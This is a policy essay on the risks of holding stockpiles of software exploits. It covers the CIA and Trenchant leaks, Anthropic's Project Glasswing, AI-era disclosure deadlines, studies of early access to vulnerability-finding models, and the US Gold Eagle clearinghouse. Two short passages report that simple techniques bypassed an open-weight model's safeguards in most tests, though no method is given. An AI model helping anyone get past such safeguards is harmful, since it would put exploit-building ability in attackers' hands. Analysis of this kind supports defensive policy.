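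According to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the leak forced the CIA to shut down some operations and alerted adversaries to its techniques. No attack comparable to WannaCry is known to have followed. One reason may be that WikiLeaks published mostly manuals and internal documents, and little source code.

Some of the evidence favors stricter secrecy. The published documents came from an internal wiki and a code repository. The investigators judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of the tools and was better protected. That protection may have kept the folder from leaking, though its size of several terabytes also made it harder to take. The investigators recommended tighter handling of zero-days under the existing classification order, with strict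 need-to-know access and separation of the people, the tools and the knowledge. The public has this account only because the report became evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted version, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### The manager who investigated his own theft

Governments also buy exploits from contractors, which have their own collections. Trenchant, a division of the American defense company L3Harris, sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, stole at least eight of Trenchant's products and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government.

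Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. He contacted the broker in April 2022 and agreed his first sale, for about $240,000, that year. His contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million.

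In October 2024 Trenchant learned, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no break-in, but it did find that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant later fired another employee whom it suspected of leaking exploits, which the employee denies. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams kept selling code and signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025, days before he met the FBI, although he had already noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians.

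Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution in addition to an earlier $1.3 million, though prosecutors had asked for $35 million. These sums are for the companies' losses, not for those of anyone the buyers attacked.

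The harm to those people is harder to establish. The US attorney said the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices, and the Treasury said Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorized user, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports. But the court records do not name the products the exploits target, so outsiders cannot check whether the products' makers have fixed the flaws.

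Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, according to Zero Day. If so, the case is weaker evidence about classification than about how to guard valuable exploits in general. But a Secret marking probably would not have stopped him, because he had a background in intelligence, an authorized reason to use the network and a senior position. A control on copying that even the general manager could not override might have stopped him.

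### An iPhone kit used by spies and then by thieves

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that can take over an iPhone when its owner visits a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) traces it through three users in 2025. A customer of an unnamed surveillance company had it in February. By summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit passed between them, but saw signs of an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits.

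Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. L3Harris did not respond to TechCrunch. Rocky Cole of the phone security company iVerify told WIRED that these were "very likely US government tools", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Nobody has shown how the kit leaked, as Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes. The leak may be connected to Williams, but the surveillance company's customer could equally have lost or sold the kit.

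iVerify estimated that attackers had used Coruna to compromise roughly 42,000 devices, according to Particle.news' *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit*. All the attacks Google saw came after January 2024, when Apple fixed the most recent browser flaw in the kit, so owners who kept their phones up to date were safe from it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, nevertheless had to tell federal agencies in March 2026 to install fixes for three of the flaws, one of which dated from 2021, as The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) reports. Later that month Google reported that several groups had adopted a second set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword. Use by several groups does not by itself show that a tool came from a government.

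### How often collections leak

The known leaks are a minimum. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted publicity, and Williams was caught after his goods appeared on the market. A spy who steals a collection for his own government has good reason to hide the theft. Companies can also be slow to disclose thefts. Insurance Journal (2025), for instance, mentions a former employee of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group who allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it in 2018.

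A yearly leak rate also needs a denominator, and nobody outside government knows how many collections exist. The known rate is

known losses ÷ (number of collections × years)

Three large losses of American exploits came to light in the twelve years from 2014 to 2025, at the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant. If the United States and its contractors held ten collections throughout, the rate of known losses would be 3 ÷ 120 collection-years, or 2.5% a year for each collection. With forty collections, it would be about 0.6%. Counting only the NSA and the CIA gives 2 ÷ 24, or about 8%, but this estimate is biased upward because it includes only agencies known to have lost their tools.

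Three events are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if the figure of ten collections is correct, three losses are consistent with any true rate from about 0.5% to 7% a year. If two thefts go unnoticed for each one that comes to light, these rates triple. The evidence therefore shows that the risk is not zero, but is consistent with almost any rate between a fraction of 1% and about 20% a year.

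Yearly percentages don't show how a leak differs from independent rediscovery. For an agency with 50 flaws, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% means losing about six a year, one at a time, and some of the finders will report them to the vendor. A 2.5% leak rate means an average loss of only 1.25 flaws a year, but the agency loses nothing in most years and may then lose all 50 at once, as working exploits, to a thief. Attackers can then hit many products before any vendor has a fix.

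### The case for secrecy after WannaCry

Defenders of stockpiles can fairly point out that Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organization WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The health service's technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April. Proper firewall settings would have protected even unpatched machines. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Hospitals in that condition were exposed to many attacks unrelated to the NSA.

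The leak still mattered. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it began using the exploit, hospitals would have had about five years to install the patch instead of two months. Some would surely have neglected it, but most computers get updated or replaced in five years. Criminals could have studied an earlier patch to locate the flaw, but they would have had to build the exploit themselves, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave them one that the NSA had used for years.

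For similar reasons, the $10 billion in damage attributed to NotPetya can't all be blamed on keeping EternalBlue secret. The malware had a second way to spread, and a military intelligence service determined to damage Ukraine might have managed without the NSA's exploit. The public evidence doesn't show how much smaller the damage would have been without it.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Failures like WannaCry are public, while an operation that stopped an attack or exposed a foreign spy usually stays classified, so the public record is bound to make stockpiles look worse than they are. The former official who called EternalBlue's results "unreal" may have been right, but outsiders can't give the claim much weight without knowing what the agency learned and whether it could have learned it another way. Inspectors with clearances could compare the benefits with the harms, and it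 would help if they had to count thefts as well as successes.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, written days after WannaCry, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and called for governments to report flaws to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them". The comparison understates how hard it is to detect the theft of an exploit, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. But the risk of theft doesn't by itself justify a total ban, since an agency could keep a few exploits under strong protection and disclose those, like EternalBlue, that would do the most harm if leaked.

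### Guarding large collections of AI findings

AI can increase the number of unpatched flaws that a thief could steal from one organization. That number is roughly how many flaws the organization finds each month multiplied by the average number of months a fix takes. A laboratory that finds 1,000 flaws a month and waits an average of three months for fixes has about 3,000 at any time, twelve times the upper estimate of 250 for the NSA. Most would be minor, and many would have no working exploit. If vendors cut the average wait to two weeks, the laboratory would hold fewer than 500, even with no improvement in its own security.

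Using AI to find exploits also creates more copies of them. A person who finds a flaw by hand may leave one set of notes, but the software running a model can record the instructions, the code it examined, each failed attempt and the working exploit. The finding may then appear in a summary, a report to the vendor, a message between engineers and several backups. The CIA's experience suggests that these are the copies to worry about, since the wiki and the repository leaked while the better-guarded final versions apparently didn't. Restricting access to the finished exploit therefore gives little protection if any engineer can search the logs.

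Deleting the logs would create another problem, because a company needs them to check whether its model or staff have misused anything. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of who ran the model and on what, move the technical details to a restricted store, and delete working exploits once users have had time to install the fix. The store should record every time someone opens or copies a file, and its manager should not be able to turn the recording off.

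More organizations will hold findings too, including AI laboratories, their contractors, security companies with special access, and the vendors waiting to write patches. Suppose each has a 2.5% chance of a leak each year, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. With a hundred, it is about 92%. The real risk could be higher or lower, since a new security company may be easier to steal from than the NSA but also have less worth stealing. Sending the full details to every organization that might use them adds to the risk, and a holder can often send a warning or a finished patch instead.

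Unlike an intelligence agency, a private holder that wants flaws fixed can send Marlow the report and a proposed patch on the day its model finds the flaw, so a thief who arrives a month later has little time left to use it. For flaws still waiting for a fix, the holder can prepare a mitigation package in advance, which the CIA had not done, with instructions for detecting attacks and protecting systems before a patch exists. It also needs an exact list of what it holds and where the copies are, so that if it discovers a theft, it can tell which vendors to call first.

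## Sharing AI findings with defenders before publication

An AI laboratory cannot classify a finding, and if it wants the flaw fixed, it has to tell someone. The large laboratories have therefore tried to control who finds out first. They limit access to their strongest models, report flaws privately to people who can fix them, and withhold the details until a fix exists or a deadline passes. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

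### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Mosk, Anthropic had not trained it to find flaws. The ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. The examples in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

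Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted defenders to search important software for vulnerabilities first. It let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, use the model, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also promised participants as much as $100 million worth of free use of its models, and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

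At first the participants had to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic then let participants share findings with outsiders if they followed responsible disclosure practices. It said the partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew. This is plausible, since no vendor wants its unpatched flaws passed around. But the agreements came close to recreating the worst feature of a Secret marking, which is that someone who needs a warning can't legally get it. Anthropic could loosen them within weeks because no law was involved.

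On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the program's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company then moved the members into a broader scheme for vetted security professionals, which has three levels of access and includes a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

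The defenders' head start lasted about five months. By early September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that it could also build complete exploits without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In June Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within six to twelve months, but Zhipu had one in about three.

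### What the disclosure policies require

A flaw that a model reports is only a candidate, because the model may be wrong. Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard of findings that it sends candidates in open-source software to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels reports that began with AI, includes a proposed patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. It searches closed-source products only with authorization, so a vendor like Marlow might have to give permission first.

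In November Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

| Step | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turn to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
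| Publish full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic changed its disclosure deadlines because the old ones assumed slow human repairs and little chance of rediscovery, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic reports more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate.

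Ines reported the Marlow flaw on 5 March, and Marlow released its patch 68 days later, within the usual 90. Under Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws, the flaw would be published on 4 April. An engaged vendor may get 14 more days, until 18 April, but Marlow's patch would still come 24 days after that. At the pre-AI rediscovery rate of 12.7% a year, the chance that someone else would find the flaw during those 24 days is about 1%. At a hypothetical rate of 50%, it is 4.5%. Publishing on 18 April, however, would reveal the flaw to every attacker before any hospital had a patch.

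Given those numbers, a short deadline protects hospitals only if it makes Marlow work faster, or if users can protect themselves without a patch. The argument for a short deadline is stronger when many people are scanning a popular open-source program with the same model. The Linux developers, for example, see duplicate reports daily. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule for flaws that vendors can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard, and it can adjust any deadline in extenuating circumstances.

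Anthropic has not always enforced its deadlines. The security company VulnCheck complained in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the deadline and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Delaying publication was probably better for users, but vendors that expect extensions have less reason to fix flaws quickly.

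OpenAI and Google have different disclosure policies. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, set no fixed deadline and kept reports private by default, which eases pressure on maintainers but gives slow vendors less reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, adopted rules in 2021 that give vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details. In July 2025, the team also began a trial of announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Google extended the trial to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws, and said that a human expert checked Big Sleep's reports before the company sent them.

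Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for exploit code. Its delay after a patch covers all "full technical details", so that users can install the fix before detailed attack instructions become public. The policy also calls for sharing details when a patch appears. VulnCheck called the earlier wording contradictory. The sensible reading is that Anthropic announces the flaw with the patch and explains how to exploit it a month later.

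Anthropic can also prove later that it knew of a flaw, without describing the flaw now. It runs the text of the finding through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a very different string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the text. Anthropic publishes the string at once and the text when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that the two match by running the formula. On 2 November, its public ledger of these strings had 7,349 entries. Until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, its entry shows only the string and a date.

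This proves that Anthropic had the text, but not that the flaw was real. The date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the string first appeared. To confirm when the string appeared, an outsider needs a saved copy of the page. An intelligence agency could use the same method to let inspectors check when it learned of a flaw, though a public ledger would reveal how many flaws the agency held.

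### What happened at the firms with early access

Mosk's November 2026 study is the best evidence on whether early access improved security. It covers 176,384 flaws in the international catalogue from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in a Chinese database. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The 13 were the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. A second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms, ended in May because some of them may have gained access in June.

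The method is to compare changes. If disclosures at both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos, then any extra growth at the firms with access is the effect of the model. For each firm and month, Mosk estimated

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws disclosed and access is 1 once a firm has the model. Against Chinese firms, *β* was 0.784, which means growth of about 120%, since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2. That is roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. A test on the same months a year before found no effect.

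| Outcome at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Share exploited within a month | Down about two-thirds | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two-thirds |
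| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

"More than doubled" is true only of the comparison with Chinese firms. Much of the difference between 120% and 40% probably comes from timing. The second comparison covers only the first two months of access. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in those months, at about 27% and 68%, and the effect grew later.

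The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact disclosures rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker can use remotely without a password about doubled. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is hard to explain without a new tool. The growth came from flaws that the firms published within three months of reserving a catalogue number, so it wasn't just a backlog of old reports.

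Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. For flaws handled by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The projects that package Linux for users still took a median of one day to fix flaws. But repairs were often slow even before the launch, when the firms that later got Mythos fixed only 28% of the flaws the Zero Day Initiative reported within 90 days. A general move to 30-day deadlines would therefore be very demanding for them.

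The fall of 60% to 70% is in the *share* of disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting, not in the number of attacks. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month, and attackers are already using four of them. The share is 1%. If the firms then disclose 1,000 flaws a month, including the same four, the share falls to 0.4%, even though attackers are using as many flaws as before. This is roughly what happened with the 13 firms, which together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

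Mosk concludes that attackers weren't using the added flaws, and calls the decline in exploitation "suggestive". Defenders have to find such flaws first to take zero-days away from attackers, but the data don't yet show that attackers have lost any. That might take longer than six months, since attackers developed most of the exploits they used in this period before Mythos existed. With only about four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate change in either direction.

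The study also followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The shift helped firms without the model, which gained some of the displaced experts. But the numbers are small. For a typical researcher who had concentrated on Glasswing code, the fall was about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a drift that began in 2025. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers.

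The study's conclusions are limited in several ways. Anthropic chose the firms, and it chose large ones. The Chinese firms disclose under stricter rules and use their own AI tools, so the study measures Mythos's advantage over those tools rather than the effect of AI in general. Mosk's data include only flaws that firms disclosed, not those still waiting for a fix. Most importantly, the data cover the release of vendors' patches but not their installation.

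### Findings that wait for a fix

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, of all severities, at the 13 firms. The figures cover different groups, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. Most of the partners' findings were still secret, so the normal repair times in Mosk's data cover only the flaws that had been disclosed. Large vendors expected the flow to continue, and Microsoft said its number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time".

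Open-source software shows the problem more clearly, because Anthropic publishes the number of findings at each stage. On 2 November the count was:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that proved valid | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
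| Findings with a known patch | 629 |

The stages are not strict subsets of one another, since 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Even so, only about one report in eight had led to a known patch. In May, the figure for high- and critical-severity flaws was one in seven, with 75 patches for 530 reports. At the time, Anthropic attributed the low number partly to how recently it had sent the reports, but that explanation is weaker five months later. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, which makes the count too low, but the undercount would have to be very large to change the conclusion that few reports have led to patches.

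Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably includes only the quick repairs, because the slow ones were not yet finished.

Subtracting the patched findings from the reported ones leaves 4,458 for which Anthropic knows of no fix. That is almost 18 times the upper estimate of 250 for the NSA's holdings. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since many of these flaws are minor, some may be false alarms, and the software's maintainers know about them. Anthropic has confirmed many other flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

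Human review is one of the bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates in early October, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. If the November figures use the same definitions, the models added nearly 9,000 candidates in under four weeks, while people checked a few hundred. Since 94% of the reviewed candidates were valid, the obvious response is to send everything unchecked. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for roughly this when it encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk. In the time that Anthropic staff took to validate and submit one Firefox flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

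Unlike Mozilla, which has paid security engineers, many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Sending them unreviewed findings would move the backlog from Anthropic to people less able to deal with it. In October, Anthropic launched *OSS Scanner*, a service that delivers unreviewed findings only to projects that sign up. On the service's web page, Anthropic describes it as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports. The new 30- and 45-day deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

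In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider program of help for defenders and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easy, and the company was now offering on-site engineers to operators of power grids and water systems. On-site help costs more than finding flaws, but it is probably closer to what defenders still need.

### The gap between a fix and its installation

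A patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw, so once it is released, users need to install it before attackers can build an exploit. AI models are good at comparing the old and new versions of a program, and Anthropic warns in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* that the time between a patch and a working exploit is shrinking.

It gives no figure for that, but Mosk's data provide a rough one. They cover flaws that became public between January 2024 and March 2026 and are known to have been exploited. For flaws in the products of the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the first evidence of an attack came a median of six days after publication. For all the other non-Chinese vendors, from large firms such as Samsung to developers of website plugins, the median was 17 days. For the Glasswing firms it was zero, because attackers were already using more than half of those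 firms' flaws when they became public. These figures depend on when somebody noticed an attack, so the real times are shorter. Most of the data also predate the strongest models. In the BeyondTrust case that Google described, attackers needed four days or less.

If attackers have a working exploit after six days, the hospital that installs Marlow's patch on the first night is safe, and the one that waits for the weekend has little time to spare. The third hospital, which has lost track of its server and doesn't install the patch until September, is exposed for more than three months. A laboratory's disclosure policy can't change that. A shorter deadline may bring the patch forward, but it won't help the hospital find its server.

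Fixes take longer to reach users when software passes through several organizations. Before the launch, Linux distributions had shipped fixes for 79% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within 30 days of publication, and 83% within 90. For other vendors' flaws, the figures were 61% and 75%. A quarter of the other vendors' flaws therefore still had no packaged fix after three months, so even a diligent hospital had nothing to install.

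Withholding technical details after a patch is released is meant to give users time to install it. This works against attackers who can't reconstruct the flaw from the patch, but there will be fewer of them as models take over that work. Defenders can also use the details to write rules that detect attacks. Anthropic's cut in the withholding period from 45 days to 30 therefore makes sense even for users who patch slowly, because being able to detect attacks may help them more than publishing the details hurts them. The cut would do more harm than good for a hospital that has no one to write or install such rules.

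Anthropic advises security teams to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using first, then the rest in order of their predicted chance of exploitation. More disclosures make the second step harder. Mosk found that the extra flaws had about the same predicted risk as earlier ones, but the number that attackers exploited did not rise. A team that patches everything above a fixed score would therefore have had many more "urgent" flaws to fix from the same vendors but no more attacks to prevent. Large vendors reduce the burden by putting hundreds of fixes in one update, so a hospital restarts its server only once.

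The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Researchers write much of this code as a demonstration, and attackers have so far not used most of it, perhaps because they have more exploits than they can handle. If AI agents remove that limit by carrying out attacks as well as preparing them, a hospital's unpatched flaws will be more dangerous than the 2026 record suggests.

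### Who gets the model late or not at all

Marlow would have been a poor candidate for Glasswing. It sells to hospitals and law firms, and an attack on it would not affect 100 million people. It could use Anthropic's public models, but Anthropic blocks most security work on them to keep attackers from misusing them. Since September, attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3 and bypass its safeguards with simple tricks. Marlow could use GLM-5.3 too, but only if its engineers know how to run it and its customers don't mind a Chinese model reading the code.

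The best argument against restricted access is that criminals can pick whichever model refuses least while honest firms wait for approval. Supporters reply that the restriction was temporary and gave defenders time. In April no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release, and an open launch would have given every attacker the same tool on the first day, when even the earliest partners had used it for only a few weeks. The Cyber Verification Program is meant for firms like Marlow, which can now apply for access.

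The argument about time is sound for the large vendors. They had the model, the source code and the staff to write patches. They disclosed far more flaws than before, but the number that attackers exploited did not rise. The argument is weaker for volunteer maintainers. Most of them received reports rather than access to the model, and few of those reports had led to known fixes when GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic now offers eligible maintainers six months of its service free, which may help them write patches but doesn't give them more time for the work.

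Critics also question whether the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This counts against the most alarming predictions but shows little else, because a month is short and an investigator who finds an exploit can rarely tell which model wrote it.

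Foreign firms and governments also worry that an American company decides whether they get access, and that the US government can overrule it. Anthropic has reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though by October it was offering the successors of both. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed against keeping findings inside a program that excluded most of them.

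Chinese and Russian firms cannot join. Mosk compares this to an export control that a private company has imposed, and notes that it may leave their products less secure than those of their American competitors. That can put Americans at risk too, though some people in Washington may regard it as a benefit. People all over the world use Chinese routers and cameras, and attackers take over large numbers of them to build networks for further attacks. An unpatched flaw in a cheap router can be used against an American hospital whose own software is fully patched. The displaced researchers may help get some of these flaws fixed, since Mosk found that they also reported more flaws in Chinese code after the launch, although that estimate rests on very few people.

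## Reporting findings to a government body in the United States, China and the European Union

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to a government as well as to the vendor, and in some places the vendor must pass the report on to the government. A government that sees many reports can notice the same flaw in several products, warn hospitals, and press a vendor that does nothing. It also acquires a list of unpatched flaws that its intelligence agencies may want to use. The United States, China and the European Union handle these reports differently.

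| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Vendors | Manufacturers |
| Which flaws | Any that a participant offers | Any in the vendor's own products | Only those that attackers are already using |
| Deadline | None | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| Recipient | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
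| Limits on use by intelligence agencies | Some, if a temporary law covers the report | None known | No explicit ban |

None of these arrangements formally requires an AI laboratory to report a flaw it finds in another company's product. But even if the laboratory tells only the vendor, a government may learn of the flaw, because the vendor may be required to report it.

### The US order of June 2026

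In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from scanning the same code twice, find and confirm flaws, and decide which patches are most urgent. The Treasury had to consult the Pentagon, through the director of the NSA, and the cybersecurity agency CISA when forming it.

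The order also covers the models themselves. Agencies must develop a classified process for testing how well a model can find and exploit flaws. The NSA's director decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The partners may themselves get access long before any public release. If the order had existed when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the government could have had Mythos Preview up to a month before Apple and Microsoft.

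The order rules out using this part to require licensing or approval of new models. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. In the same month, it forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security concerns and did not relent until weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer might share a model early in the hope of avoiding harsher action.

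The order classifies only the benchmarking. The ownership condition in the Obama administration's order still protects the flaws that a private company's model finds from classification. That protection is weaker if the company's staff have seen classified test results about the same flaw, so the company should limit who sees those results.

The order doesn't mention the VEP, the process for deciding whether to disclose or keep a flaw. The omission matters most during the 30 days of early access. If an NSA analyst uses a covered frontier model to search Marlow's program and finds the flaw, the VEP charter applies as it would to any other flaw the government discovers. But the agency would have had up to a month to search before the defenders got the same model. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, so a developer could ask for a ban on searching for flaws to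 exploit, but the order doesn't guarantee one.

### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun to take in flaws and rank them. Its software collects reports produced by AI tools, removes duplicates and checks whether the flaws are real. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it then passes selected reports to VINCE, a web platform where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a flaw before publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020 and has coordinated disclosures since 1988. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* instead describes Gold Eagle as working within VINCE, and the government has published too little to show which account is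 correct.

Suppose a laboratory submits 400 findings. The software might discard 30 that others have already reported, and forward one in a widely used component to VINCE. A coordinator could then contact every vendor known to have built that component into a product. This would help the laboratory, which may know of only one of those vendors. CISA says Gold Eagle doesn't replace ordinary disclosure. In guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), it tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE.

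Experts disagree about how much a clearinghouse adds. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had assigned the role. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could help if it confirmed findings before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. She pointed out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that it can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants.

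Her more serious doubt is about staff. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Under Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws, a report that waited 30 days would reach Marlow on the day Anthropic was due to publish. A laboratory can avoid this delay by contacting Marlow directly, and most finders will probably keep doing so. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse mainly for flaws that need national coordination.

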